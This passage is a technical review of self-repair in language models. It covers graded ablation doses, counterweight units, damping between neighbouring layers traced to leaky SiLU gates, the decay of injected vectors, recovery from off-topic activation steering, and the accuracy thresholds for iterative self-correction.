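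This test is too weak to detect some thresholds. Suppose a unit contributes nothing until the core's signal is gone, and then its contribution rises steadily to 1 at full reversal. Its values at +1, 0 and −1 are 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting line has a slope of −0.5, and at the half doses it is wrong by only 8% of the unit's range. The median error in the real data was 9%, so the test would not detect such a threshold in a typical unit.

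For the strongest counterweights in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, however, the largest error was only 1.4 to 2.4% of the range, which rules out a threshold at zero. In Gemma it was 7.2%. The group also added a curved term to the fits, which would remove about 90% of the misfit for the invented unit but removed only 3 to 9% in the four models. Most of the units therefore probably have no sharp threshold in this range.

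The responses are also only approximately straight. A parabola through the responses at the three original doses predicted those at the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Some of that improvement may come from letting true and false statements have different slopes. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth, approximately linear response, but does not show that a line fits better than every other smooth curve.

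If the gains were constant, a unit's response to two core neurons together should equal the sum of its responses to each, provided that neither neuron acts through the other. In Mistral, the joint response was larger than the sum at low doses. In Gemma, it was slightly smaller than the sum. Reversing both core neurons changed the opposing units' contributions by an average of 0.43, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 for reversing each alone. A constant γ is therefore only an approximation when the signal reaches a unit by more than one route.

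### Ordinary ablations as uncontrolled doses

The dose formula applies to any value an experimenter gives the core, including the values used in standard ablations. Take the neuron with activations of 5 and 1 again. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which for the true statement is a dose of

λ = 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5

This goes beyond full reversal. For the false statement, Δ is +4 and the dose is +1.5, so zeroing the neuron strengthens its normal signal by half. The two doses average to zero, although zeroing removes neither statement's signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of 0 only if the midpoint is zero.

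Mean ablation works better on average. If the neuron's mean over a balanced set of statements is 3, setting the neuron to 3 gives this pair a dose of 0. But the formula divides by Δ, so a pair whose activations differ only slightly can receive a large dose. For a pair with activations of 4.2 and 3.4, the same ablation gives the first statement a dose of −2. In the four models, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

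With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement. A replacement from another true-or-false statement with the same answer gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1. The doses average about 0, but few individual runs are close to 0. This may be why McGrath and colleagues found that their results in Chinchilla depended heavily on the replacement prompt, and it could explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed. Neither study measured doses, so nobody knows how much of the variation this explains.

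Unlike a dose of −1, a fixed replacement also cannot reverse the difference between the core's activations on true and false statements. It gives the core the same activation on both, so it can only remove the difference. Reversal requires a different replacement for each statement.

### Standing opposition and recruited backups

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that "compensation is a standing coefficient", meaning the opposition exists before any damage and ablation only releases it. Gong and colleagues write instead that ablating a primary component can activate a dormant backup.

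If the opposition is always active, slightly weakening the primary component should raise the later unit's contribution in proportion to the effect of removing the signal completely. If a backup has to be switched on, small amounts of damage should not affect it, and the slope of its response should change at the point where it switches on.

A backup can be dormant and still have a standing slope, however, so "dormant" does not necessarily imply a switch. In the formula from Gong and colleagues' proof, q + (1 − q)·b, q is the presence of the primary heads and b is the backup's activity. The backup contributes (1 − q)·b, which rises in a straight line from 0 to b if q falls gradually from 1 to 0. With q as the dose, this is a counterweight whose "own" is b and whose γ is −b, and the two cancel in the intact model, where q = 1.

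Gong and colleagues also found no switch when they gradually weakened GPT-2 small's name movers. They measured the size of the backups' output and how much the right name's lead fell when they then ablated a backup head. The average fall was 0.047 logits with the name movers intact, rose to 0.062, 0.076 and 0.090 as the name movers were weakened, and reached 0.104 with them removed. This increase is almost exactly linear and starts from nearly half the final value, so the backups' average importance, like their output, grows steadily.

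Ahmad and colleagues ran their own test on GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in having the two names exchanged. The core was the two name movers in layer 9. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of the ten followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. They included five heads the study labels as backups and the third name mover, in layer 10. The strongest was the copy suppression head L10H7, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the next largest in magnitude.

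The other three heads are more informative about the dispute. The contribution of one of them, the negative name mover in layer 11, fell and then rose as the dose changed. L10H7 feeds into this head and was also responding to the core. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the core, the curve became nearly straight, and the share of variance explained by a straight line rose from 41% to 97%. An apparent bend in a head's curve can therefore come from another component that responds to the core and feeds into that head.

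The remaining two heads, both labelled as backups, barely responded. Gong and colleagues use one of them, head 6 in layer 10, to illustrate a dormant backup. When they removed the name movers, its direct contribution to the right name's lead rose from 0.07 to 0.21. In the graded experiment, its γ was −0.012 (standard error 0.007), which is not reliably different from zero.

Deleting the name movers and scaling their dose may disturb different signals. The dose scale changes only what differs between the two sentences of a pair, the name being copied. At a dose of 0, the name movers still produce the part of their output that both sentences share. If that part carries a signal that some name has already been copied, and that signal holds a backup back, the backup would respond to deleting the name movers but not to any dose. This would fit the evidence from McDougall and colleagues that the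 signal holding most backup heads back is not the part of the output that promotes the right name. Nobody has tested this explanation on this head.

The count of seven also depends on details of the analysis. With the reference that Ahmad and colleagues used for the four larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes, although the lines predicted results at the half doses less well. When they refitted the lines without the intact model's data, two of the ten heads lost their reliable slopes, and one head that the core cannot influence gained one.

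Both sets of data support a gradual response that is already present in the intact model, and neither shows a sudden switch. But they are better evidence of the response's size than of how it arises, because E(λ) is a total effect. It can change either because a unit's activation changes or because later layers use the same activation differently, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open which of these happens. They also acknowledge that their results do not rule out "genuine gating", their term for a unit with no slope near +1 that becomes active only under ablation.

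### Rescaling and the limits of the test

Ahmad and colleagues put the contribution of rescaling at no more than 4.5%, a figure that comes from the layer 27 neuron in Qwen at a dose of −7. If normalisation multiplies everything by a factor s, a unit's contribution changes from E to s·E, a difference of (s − 1)·E. Here s was 0.89 and the original contribution was −2.86, so rescaling accounts for 0.31 of the total rise of 6.94. At a dose of −1, the largest share was 0.6%. They checked three of the four models, with 50 pairs each.

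The 4.5% and the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated come from different kinds of intervention. Rushing and Nanda also measured how much rescaling restored the output, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measured how much rescaling inflated one unit's contribution. On Gemma's false statements, for example, reversing the core made the normalisation enlarge everything by 8%, which restored roughly 0.2 of the 2.6 logits that the margin would otherwise have lost, also about 8%. The 4.5% is therefore not a limit on how much rescaling contributes to self-repair as a whole.

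The choice of units also limits the findings. The group selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, and did so before running any doses so that they could not pick units that gave good results. However, 6,310 units in Qwen alone meet this criterion, and the group tested 22 of them, 16 of which the core could influence. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units, and the slopes do not show how much of the models' total self-repair these units account for.

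All the measurements in the four larger models come from one true-or-false task and one token, the first word of the answer. The task suits the method because its two answers give every statement an opposite. With more than two answers, each later unit could respond to a different mixture of the distinctions between the answers. Setting the core to a single value would then give different units different doses, and the experimenter would need a separate scale for each unit.

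## Damping between neighbouring layers

The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured are single units, and they appeared when an experimenter changed a neuron. Whole layers also oppose each other on ordinary text, without any intervention. Patrawala and colleagues found an average cosine of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families. This opposition could be regulation, in which each layer removes the previous layer's mistakes, or passive damping, which shrinks whatever is there, right or wrong.

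### Measuring the opposition

A layer's contribution is the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. Patrawala and colleagues averaged the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. Where the effect occurred, the average for neighbouring layers was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. The opposition was clearest in the first two-thirds of each model.

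Two random vectors in the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama 3.1 8B are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of −0.2 is much less likely to arise by chance there than in two dimensions. The cosine of two such vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, which puts even −0.1 more than six standard deviations below zero. Real layers favour certain directions, which makes larger cosines more likely by chance. When Patrawala and colleagues allowed for this by pairing independent samples of the two layers' actual outputs, a typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from the mean.

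Both comparisons treat the layers as unrelated, although the second layer reads what the first has written. The comparisons rule out chance, but they do not rule out any particular cause. Patrawala and colleagues therefore scaled the first layer's contribution by factors from zero to two before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the scaled contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, the second layer often wrote in the missing contribution's direction.

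They interpret the opposition as "propose-and-reject". In the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as possible meanings of the token "202", and the next layer, with more context, would remove the wrong ones. In support, they found more opposition on numbers and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, than on words such as "sustainability". They also split the first layer's contribution into perpendicular directions and examined the fifty strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. When they made a small addition along one of these directions, the next layer tended either to cancel it completely or to enlarge it by about half, which looks selective. They acknowledge that they did not test the propose-and-reject hypothesis itself.

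### Random vectors receive most of the damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan did test it. They split what a layer writes along the previous contribution into two parts. Co-writing is what the layer would write in that direction if the previous contribution were absent. Damping is how much less it writes because the contribution is present. In units of the previous contribution:

net writing = co-writing − damping

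In Llama-3.2-1B, co-writing of 0.257 minus damping of 0.502 gives a net of −0.245. This split also explains why a layer may support a contribution that an experimenter has removed, since the removal ends the damping but leaves the co-writing. An ablation study would count this change as self-repair because the next layer restores about half of the lost contribution.

If the next layer were selectively removing bad contributions, it should damp a meaningless vector much less than a real contribution. Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced the contribution with a random vector of the same length and ran the layer again. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damping fell only to 0.429. If the layer damped the real contribution by that amount, the net writing would be 0.257 − 0.429 = −0.172, so 70% of the opposition would remain.

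They also tried random vectors that favour the same directions as the previous layer's contributions but carry no particular token's content. For the six models with clear opposition, the results divide it as follows:

| Part of the opposition | Share |
|---|---|
| Damping that any random vector receives | 55% to 70% |
| Extra damping of vectors that resemble the previous layer's contributions | 26% to 41% |
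| Damping specific to the token's own contribution | −2% to 12% |

In three models with weak opposition, only 40% to 50% of the opposition would remain if the layer damped previous contributions at the same rate as random vectors. This refuted Dam and Gopalakrishnan's claim that most of the opposition is unspecific, under a rule they had fixed in advance. They reply that weak opposition is a small difference between damping and co-writing, which are both larger. In Llama-2-7B, damping is 0.169 and co-writing is 0.126, so the net opposition is 0.043. A random vector receives damping of about 0.143, which is only 15% less but would reduce the net opposition to 0.017. In all three models, the layer damped the real contributions less than it damped random vectors resembling them. Rejection would produce the opposite result.

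These figures exclude each layer's average contribution and the five dimensions of the stream that are largest at every token. With both included, the result for random vectors held in five of the six models that showed clear opposition, and the result for resembling vectors held in four.

A layer that rejects mistakes should also damp a contribution more where it fits the context badly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the quarter of contexts in which the next token was most surprising with the quarter in which it was least surprising. In five of the six models, damping beyond the random rate differed by at most 4% of the net opposition. In the sixth, OLMo-1B, it was 10% higher in the surprising contexts. To check that the test could detect rejection, they calculated that an artificial rejector that removed a quarter of the contribution in the worse-fitting half of contexts would have raised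 the difference to between 100% and 190%.

They also divided each contribution into the parts that made the model's prediction worse and the parts that improved it. The next MLP damped both at nearly the same rate, with a harmful-to-helpful ratio of 0.98 to 1.02. The response to fifty directions had appeared selective, with some directions cancelled and others enlarged, but they found a similar split when they used another token's contribution, although fewer directions were enlarged.

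The MLP showed one small sign of selectivity. In three models, it damped directions 1.04 to 1.14 times as much when they favoured a badly fitting next token as when they favoured a fitting one. The MLP may therefore reject badly fitting tokens, but this accounts for little of the opposition.

### The leak in a closed gate

Most of the damping comes from a detail of how modern MLPs work. In a gated MLP, each neuron takes two readings of the stream. It passes the first, the gate reading, through a function such as SiLU, multiplies the result by the second reading, and writes the product back along a fixed output direction. SiLU is

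SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

For a large positive t, the function is close to t, and the gate is open. For a negative t, the gate is closed, but the function returns a small negative number instead of zero, with a minimum of about −0.28.

Suppose that a neuron's gate reading is −1, so that SiLU returns −0.269. The neuron's second reading finds 2 units along some direction, and the neuron writes back along the same direction with a weight of 0.1:

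−0.269 × 2 × 0.1 ≈ −0.054

The closed neuron removes about 2.7% of what it read. If it had read −2 units, it would have written +0.054, again reducing the magnitude. Ten such neurons would remove about 27%. If the gate were open at +1, SiLU would return 0.731, and the same neuron would increase the magnitude of what it read.

At any token, between 62% and 83% of the gates in the ten gated models were closed. In the layers studied, more than half of the neurons wrote at least partly along the direction they read. Neurons that did this with closed gates produced 71% to 140% of the damping. The figure can exceed 100% because neurons that do this with open gates have the opposite effect.

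Dam and Gopalakrishnan then set the negative values to zero in one MLP at a time, keeping its input fixed. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. When they randomly dropped values from open gates instead, neighbouring contributions opposed each other more strongly.

This result mostly follows from the breakdown by neuron, because the input could not change. Further training without the leak was a stronger test, since other neurons could have taken over the damping. Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed the leak from every layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B while training it on 249 million tokens. The damping did not return, and the cosine ended at +0.02, compared with −0.17 after the same training with the leak intact. The model also became worse at predicting text, but two versions that kept the leak and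 lost about as much accuracy still showed the opposition.

Damping can also come from sources other than the leak. In Pythia-160M and GPT-2, whose MLPs have no gates, it comes from active neurons that write against the direction they read. Damping can also develop during training. In OLMo-1B, it grew from 0.004 to 0.304 over training while co-writing changed little. Later layers seem to depend on damping even though it does not distinguish good content from bad. Restoring what an MLP had removed from the previous contribution harmed predictions 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as adding an equally large piece of another document's contribution.

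### How fast an added vector fades

Damping of this kind should also shrink a vector that an experimenter adds. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked the model which of ten sentences contained the added vector. Its accuracy reached 88%, but only when they added the vector in an early layer. To find out why, they ran the model with and without the vector and projected the difference between the two streams onto the vector. The projection decayed exponentially over later layers.

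Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network "actively attenuates perturbations". They plot the decay but give no rate. They also report no comparison with random vectors, so the decay does not show that the network treats the concept as an error. They found that the two streams became more alike in direction, but this can happen even if the difference between them stays the same size, because the stream usually grows from layer to layer. For example, a difference of 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.89 between the two streams, and the cosine rises to 0.99 if the stream's length is 40.

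An exponential decay is what the repeated-correction formula, (1 − k)^n, predicts when every layer removes the same fraction k. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the decay over one layer in the same model. An average middle layer damped the previous contribution by 0.289, which was 1.17 times its damping of a random vector, so k for a random vector is about 0.25. (Co-writing does not matter here, since it occurs in both runs and the subtraction removes it.) The gain per layer is therefore 0.75, and after eight layers the remaining fraction is

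(1 − 0.25)^8 ≈ 0.10

The projection would halve about every two and a half layers. An engineer who saw only the remaining 10% might infer a loop gain of 9, but the same reduction could occur without a loop or any mechanism for detecting the concept.

This estimate assumes that the direction stays the same from layer to layer, but a projection can also fall because the vector has turned. A vector that rotates by 60 degrees without shrinking loses half of its projection. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated how each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B transforms small changes, and found that nearly all the transformations involve rotation. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that the change caused by a steering vector soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained to steer the model from later layers, even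 though steering at different layers had similar effects on performance. An experimenter should therefore measure the length of the whole difference between the streams as well as its projection.

A single k cannot describe every vector either. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the middle layers of Llama shrink most directions. Across the whole model, small changes at the input reach the output mainly through about seven of 4,096 directions. A random vector lies almost entirely outside those seven, so its decay may be a poor guide to how a vector within them decays.

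Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the opposition between layers explains why steering often needs very large vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that Qwen2.5-0.5B needed smaller vectors after further training without the leak. But a version that kept the leak and had its open gates capped needed vectors almost as small, so it is still unclear whether the opposition is the cause.

### Regulation or passive damping

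Injection experiments have a more basic limitation, because a regulator and a passive damper can respond to an added vector in exactly the same way. Suppose the stream contains x units along some direction and the context sets a target of x*. A damper removes k·x, and a regulator removes k·(x − x*). If k is 0.25, x is 10 and x* is 8, the damper removes 2.5 units and the regulator removes 0.5. If the experimenter adds 4 units, the damper removes 3.5 and the regulator 1.5. Both remove one more unit than before, a quarter of the addition, so the added vector decays identically in both cases.

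Distinguishing them requires varying the error while keeping the amount in the stream constant. Comparing well-fitting and badly fitting contexts comes close to this, and the result favours passive damping as the explanation for a layer's response to the layer before it.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) presents some evidence of dependence on error at a larger scale. Finlayson and colleagues replaced the entire stream at one token with a synthetic vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, many layers shortened the synthetic vectors, while real activations grew. Over later layers, the synthetic vectors began to grow at the normal rate, which they interpret as a return to the regions that real activations occupy. This evidence is indirect,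 because a normal growth rate does not show where a vector has gone. If they are right, the layers respond to how unusual an activation is, not just to its size.

Finlayson and colleagues call this process passive, by analogy with a dead trout whose body shape lets it swim upstream in turbulent water. Passive processes can still correct errors. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom without a controller, whereas one in honey only slows down. The finding need not conflict with that of Dam and Gopalakrishnan, who made a much smaller change by replacing only one layer's contribution.

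Regulation should also be specific to direction, because a system that corrects errors must leave meaningful signals alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the stream in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the output. The change was almost zero for small rotations but not for larger ones. Damping by a constant fraction would not produce this plateau, because the change would then grow in proportion to the rotation.

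They compared directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two concepts. They summarised the comparison with an exponent p, which is 2 if a mixture takes effect as easily as a single concept and higher if it needs a larger push. In Gemma-2-9B, the median was 2.30 for concepts and 2.02 for random directions. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture needs a push larger by a factor of

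2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2.3 this is 1.046, so the mixture needs a push about 5% larger. The preference for concepts is consistent but small, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect it would be larger if they knew the model's true feature directions.

To show regulation, a response must depend on the error relative to some target, as well as on direction. A boat meets more resistance moving sideways than forwards, but the water does not regulate its position. In another experiment, Finlayson and colleagues pushed the activation at a single token of Llama 3 8B Instruct into a region typical of refusals, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. Later layers did not undo the push, and the activations at the following tokens also fell in the refusal region. (Recovery over many generated tokens could use the feedback loop through the text, which is not available to layers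 within a single pass.) If the layers regulate anything within a single pass, their target is probably an activation typical of real text, whether or not it suits the text at hand.

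## Resistance to steering during text generation

Within one forward pass, later layers damp an added vector, but they cannot react to the words the model produces. Over a longer text, the model can react to its own words because it reads back each token it has written. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats the context, or all the text so far, as the state of this feedback loop. If a disturbance makes the model write something off topic, those words enter the context, and the model can respond to them. McKenzie and colleagues studied whether models recover in this way while the steering continues, and called such recovery endogenous steering resistance.

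### A push towards the wrong topic

They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, each with a direction in the residual stream. For each question, they excluded the 100 features that were most active in the model's normal answer. Where the features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because it is hard to tell whether an answer has drifted towards something like a polite refusal. They then picked a feature at random from the rest and added its direction at one layer for every token the model wrote.

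Weak steering had hardly any effect, and very strong steering produced gibberish. The group therefore tuned the strength for each feature until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the models scored about 90.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, another language model, split each response into separate attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first, by any margin. In one example, the group asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's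 law, from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and recovered in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 responses. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of responses steered with directions derived from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, but that is only about ten of 278 responses.

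These rates do not count cases where a model drifts back to the question without saying so. The group tried a broader judge for such cases but did not use it, because a human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to responses the judge had scored 8 or more. They chose the steering layer in two models partly because recovery was easier to see there. Only one model had more than 27 billion parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of design or training.

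Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of responses that started over to 31.7% and the share that recovered to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded, as before. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also increased restarts but not their success rate.

### Ablating the features linked to recovery

McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features that might be involved by comparing answers paired with their own questions to the same answers paired with the wrong ones. Ablating all 26 in Llama-3.3-70B during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts remained about as good as before. Ablating random features that were equally active did not reduce recoveries (4.2%).

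The group had found the features using the original 38 questions, so they also tested 20 new ones. On these, recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. With about 240 responses in each condition, that is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9, which is too small to confirm the effect.

The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happen without them. Other features may have compensated for the ablation, in which case the drop in recoveries understates what the 26 do in the intact model. The features do not seem to be a simple detector of off-topic text. Eight were more active when the answer fitted the question, and on the new questions, ablating only those eight reduced recoveries about as much as ablating only the other 18.

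During the off-topic part of responses that later recovered, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active as in responses that needed no correction. The features could be reacting to the steering vector or to the off-topic words already generated. Both are present while the loop is running, so a recording of the activations cannot separate their effects.

### Off-topic text without the push

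McKenzie and colleagues separated them by prefilling, or supplying the beginning of the model's answer. They gave Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered, off-topic response and let it continue with the steering switched off. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the supplied text, but in only 2% to 3% of steered runs on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones.

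In the prefilled runs, the only trace of steering is the text it produced. That text is evidently enough to trigger a restart, so the model does not need to detect steering in its own activations to start over. The success rates also suggest that continued steering spoils many of the corrections. The difference in restart rates is harder to interpret, because every prefilled answer began off topic, while some of the steered answers may have stayed on topic and needed no correction.

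### On-topic text with the push still on

A restart puts on-topic words into the context, and those words might be all that keeps the rest of the answer on topic. To test this, the group took 447 episodes of recovery and compared three kinds of steered text, using a simpler relevance score:

| Steered text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Written from the start of the answer | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic passage from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
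| Written after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage was as long as the text that followed the model's correction. It raised the score by about 22 points, while the natural recovery was about 46 points above the baseline. Recent on-topic text therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text. It might also come from internal mechanisms that the correction triggers, or from the model using the steering vector itself as a sign of what to suppress. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

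Selection may also explain some of the remaining half. The group counted an episode as recovery only if the last attempt beat the first, so all the natural texts had succeeded, while the continuations after a supplied passage included failures. Rerunning the steered model from just after each correction and scoring every new continuation would make the comparison fairer.

### What fixing the text cuts

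Steering can affect a token directly, through the later layers at that token's position. It can also act through the text, because tokens generated under steering become part of the input for later tokens. Finally, it can act through the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model need not compute them again. Results computed under steering carry traces of it.

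Fixing the text cuts the path through the words, because the next input token stays the same whatever token the model would have chosen. The direct path and the cache remain, but they form no loop, since a model can process a fixed text in a single forward pass. An experimenter can therefore open the loop through the words without the kind of surgery that the rabbit experiments required.

Prefilling keeps the path through the words and removes the other two paths. The matched passage keeps the steering but replaces the words. Both controls open the feedback loop only briefly, because the model takes its own output as input again as soon as the supplied text ends. They change the state from which the loop starts.

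Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered a reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a direction that made it less likely to question its own work, and added this direction only at paragraph breaks. He ran 789 finished answers through the model twice, once with steering and once without, keeping the tokens the same. The probability of a token immediately after a steered break changed by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by no more than about a fifth. The cache may matter more in the experiments of McKenzie and colleagues, who steered at every token.

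Vitenko also found no sign that the model recovered over a long answer. Steering reduced the share of 31st to 50th paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt from 46.8% to zero. However, steering in this direction suppresses words such as "Wait" that models usually use to signal a correction, so it may have disabled the response that would have opposed it.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, compared supplied text with text the models wrote themselves, without steering. They showed models sentences labelled by the activations each sentence produced along a given direction, then asked the models to imitate one of the labels. The models shifted their activations much further when they wrote their own sentence than when the experimenters supplied one. Some shift remained with the supplied sentence, so the choice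 of words accounted for much of the effect but not all of it.

Training has also long used fixed text, with models usually learning to predict the next token of text that somebody else wrote. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, compare this to identifying a system in open loop. They warn that a model fitted this way can look accurate and still perform badly once its own output becomes its input.

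### A loop that can also amplify

Reading its own output does not always help a model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that in tasks with many simple steps, a model's earlier mistakes in the context led to further mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved its performance. The paper calls this buildup of mistakes a "negative feedback loop", but in engineering terms it is positive feedback, because errors produce more errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect did not depend on the model's size and disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the harm from generating text freely did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and suggests that a tendency to recover may have limited it.

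In the steering experiments, on-topic text made further on-topic text more likely, which is positive feedback, while off-topic text sometimes triggered a restart, which is negative feedback. McKenzie and colleagues noticed that most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely derailed, a pattern that positive feedback would tend to produce. A steered model seems to stay with its current topic until an occasional restart moves it to the other one, rather than correcting in proportion to the error.

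### When another round of correction helps

Self-correction can also take place over whole answers, when a user or a program asks a model to review and revise its work. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng treat the same model as both the plant and the controller. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, and a round of revision can move it from one state to the other. The correction rate c is the share of incorrect answers that become correct, and the error-introduction rate e is the share of correct answers that become incorrect. If the accuracy before the round is A, then

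new accuracy = A·(1 − e) + (1 − A)·c

Accuracy rises only if the gains, (1 − A)·c, exceed the losses, A·e. Rearranging gives the threshold:

c/e > A/(1 − A)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers (c) and spoils 10% of the right ones (e). The ratio c/e is 2, below the threshold of 0.8/0.2 = 4 above which accuracy would rise. One round corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, leaving 76 correct. A second round leaves about 73. If the model starts with only 60 correct answers, one round at the same rates corrects 8 and spoils 6, so accuracy rises to 62%.

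If the rates stay constant, both cases approach the same accuracy, c/(c + e), or about 67%. Each round multiplies the distance to that level by 1 − c − e, here 0.7. Yang, Zhang and colleagues give a formula of this form for repeated rounds in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. The process has no built-in target of 67%, so this is another steady level without a set point.

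The threshold rises with the model's accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and calculates that c must be more than 3 times e at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times e at 95%. It applies the condition to an earlier result in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 mathematics problems, but only 183 after reviewing its answers. With nine wrong answers to fix, c would have had to be over 21 times e for the review to help. The condition is exact for a single round, but using it to predict later rounds assumes that the rates stay constant. They may well change, because the questions still wrong after one round are probably the harder ones.

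Liu and Meng tested seven models on three sets of questions. Models with an error-introduction rate below 0.5% did not lose accuracy, and o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, but GPT-5 lost accuracy. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it reduced its error-introduction rate from 2% to zero and changed its accuracy loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.2.

The same reasoning suggests why a restart is likely to help under steering. If we loosely treat a first-attempt score of 30 as 30% accuracy, the threshold is only 0.43, so restarts can help on average even if a bad answer is less likely to improve than a good one is to get worse. At the unsteered score of about 90, the threshold is about 9, so a bad answer would have to be more than about nine times as likely to improve as a good one is to get worse.

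### What a loop-gain estimate would need

None of these experiments gives a loop gain for steering resistance. Estimating one would first require steering at several strengths. McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, and the share of responses that started over peaked at 2.7%, at a strength slightly below the one they usually used. At higher strengths, the text became repetitive and recovery grew rarer. Because this share rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, no single gain can describe the whole range, and an experimenter should start with weak steering.

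The experimenter would also need a graded measure of how much of the steering's effect feeds back through the generated text. Counting restarts is too coarse. A better measure might be the increase, at each position, in the total probability of words related to the steered topic.

For the open loop, the steered model would read a fixed text that it had written without steering. For the closed loop, it would write freely under the same push, and the experimenter would average over many runs because the choice of tokens is partly random. Then

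L = (open-loop increase / closed-loop increase) − 1

If steering raises the probability of off-topic words by 10 percentage points with the text fixed and by 4 points when the model writes freely, L is 1.5. If the increase during free writing is instead 30 points, L is about −0.67, meaning the feedback loop has tripled the effect of steering.

The average could still be misleading. If 4% of responses recovered completely and the text had no effect on the rest, the formula would give a loop gain of about 0.04, which describes neither group. The experimenter would therefore need to examine individual responses as well as the average.

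## A measurement procedure for self-repair in a language model

No published study has put one language model through all the measurements needed to find how much self-repair it shows and what mechanism is responsible. Most of these measurements exist separately, and they fit together in eight steps:

1. Fix the inputs and the output measure. Every ablation study does this in some form.
2. Apply graded doses that weaken and strengthen the component, with random vectors as controls. Ahmad and colleagues graded the dose and Dam and Gopalakrishnan used random vectors, but in separate experiments.
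3. Measure the direct effect with everything downstream frozen, and the total effect with nothing frozen. This is established practice.
4. Freeze one downstream group at a time to find its share of the repair. Gong and colleagues did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small.
5. Check whether the shares add up, and measure the interactions if they do not. Several papers from 2026 measure interactions, though between ablations and not between frozen responses.
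6. Disturb the stream at a later point, to see whether the correction follows the source of a signal or the state of the stream. Published experiments only come close to this.
7. Look for a set point. This is mostly a proposal.
8. Predict interventions that played no part in the fitting. Ahmad and colleagues did so for doses, and extending it to the other steps is a proposal.

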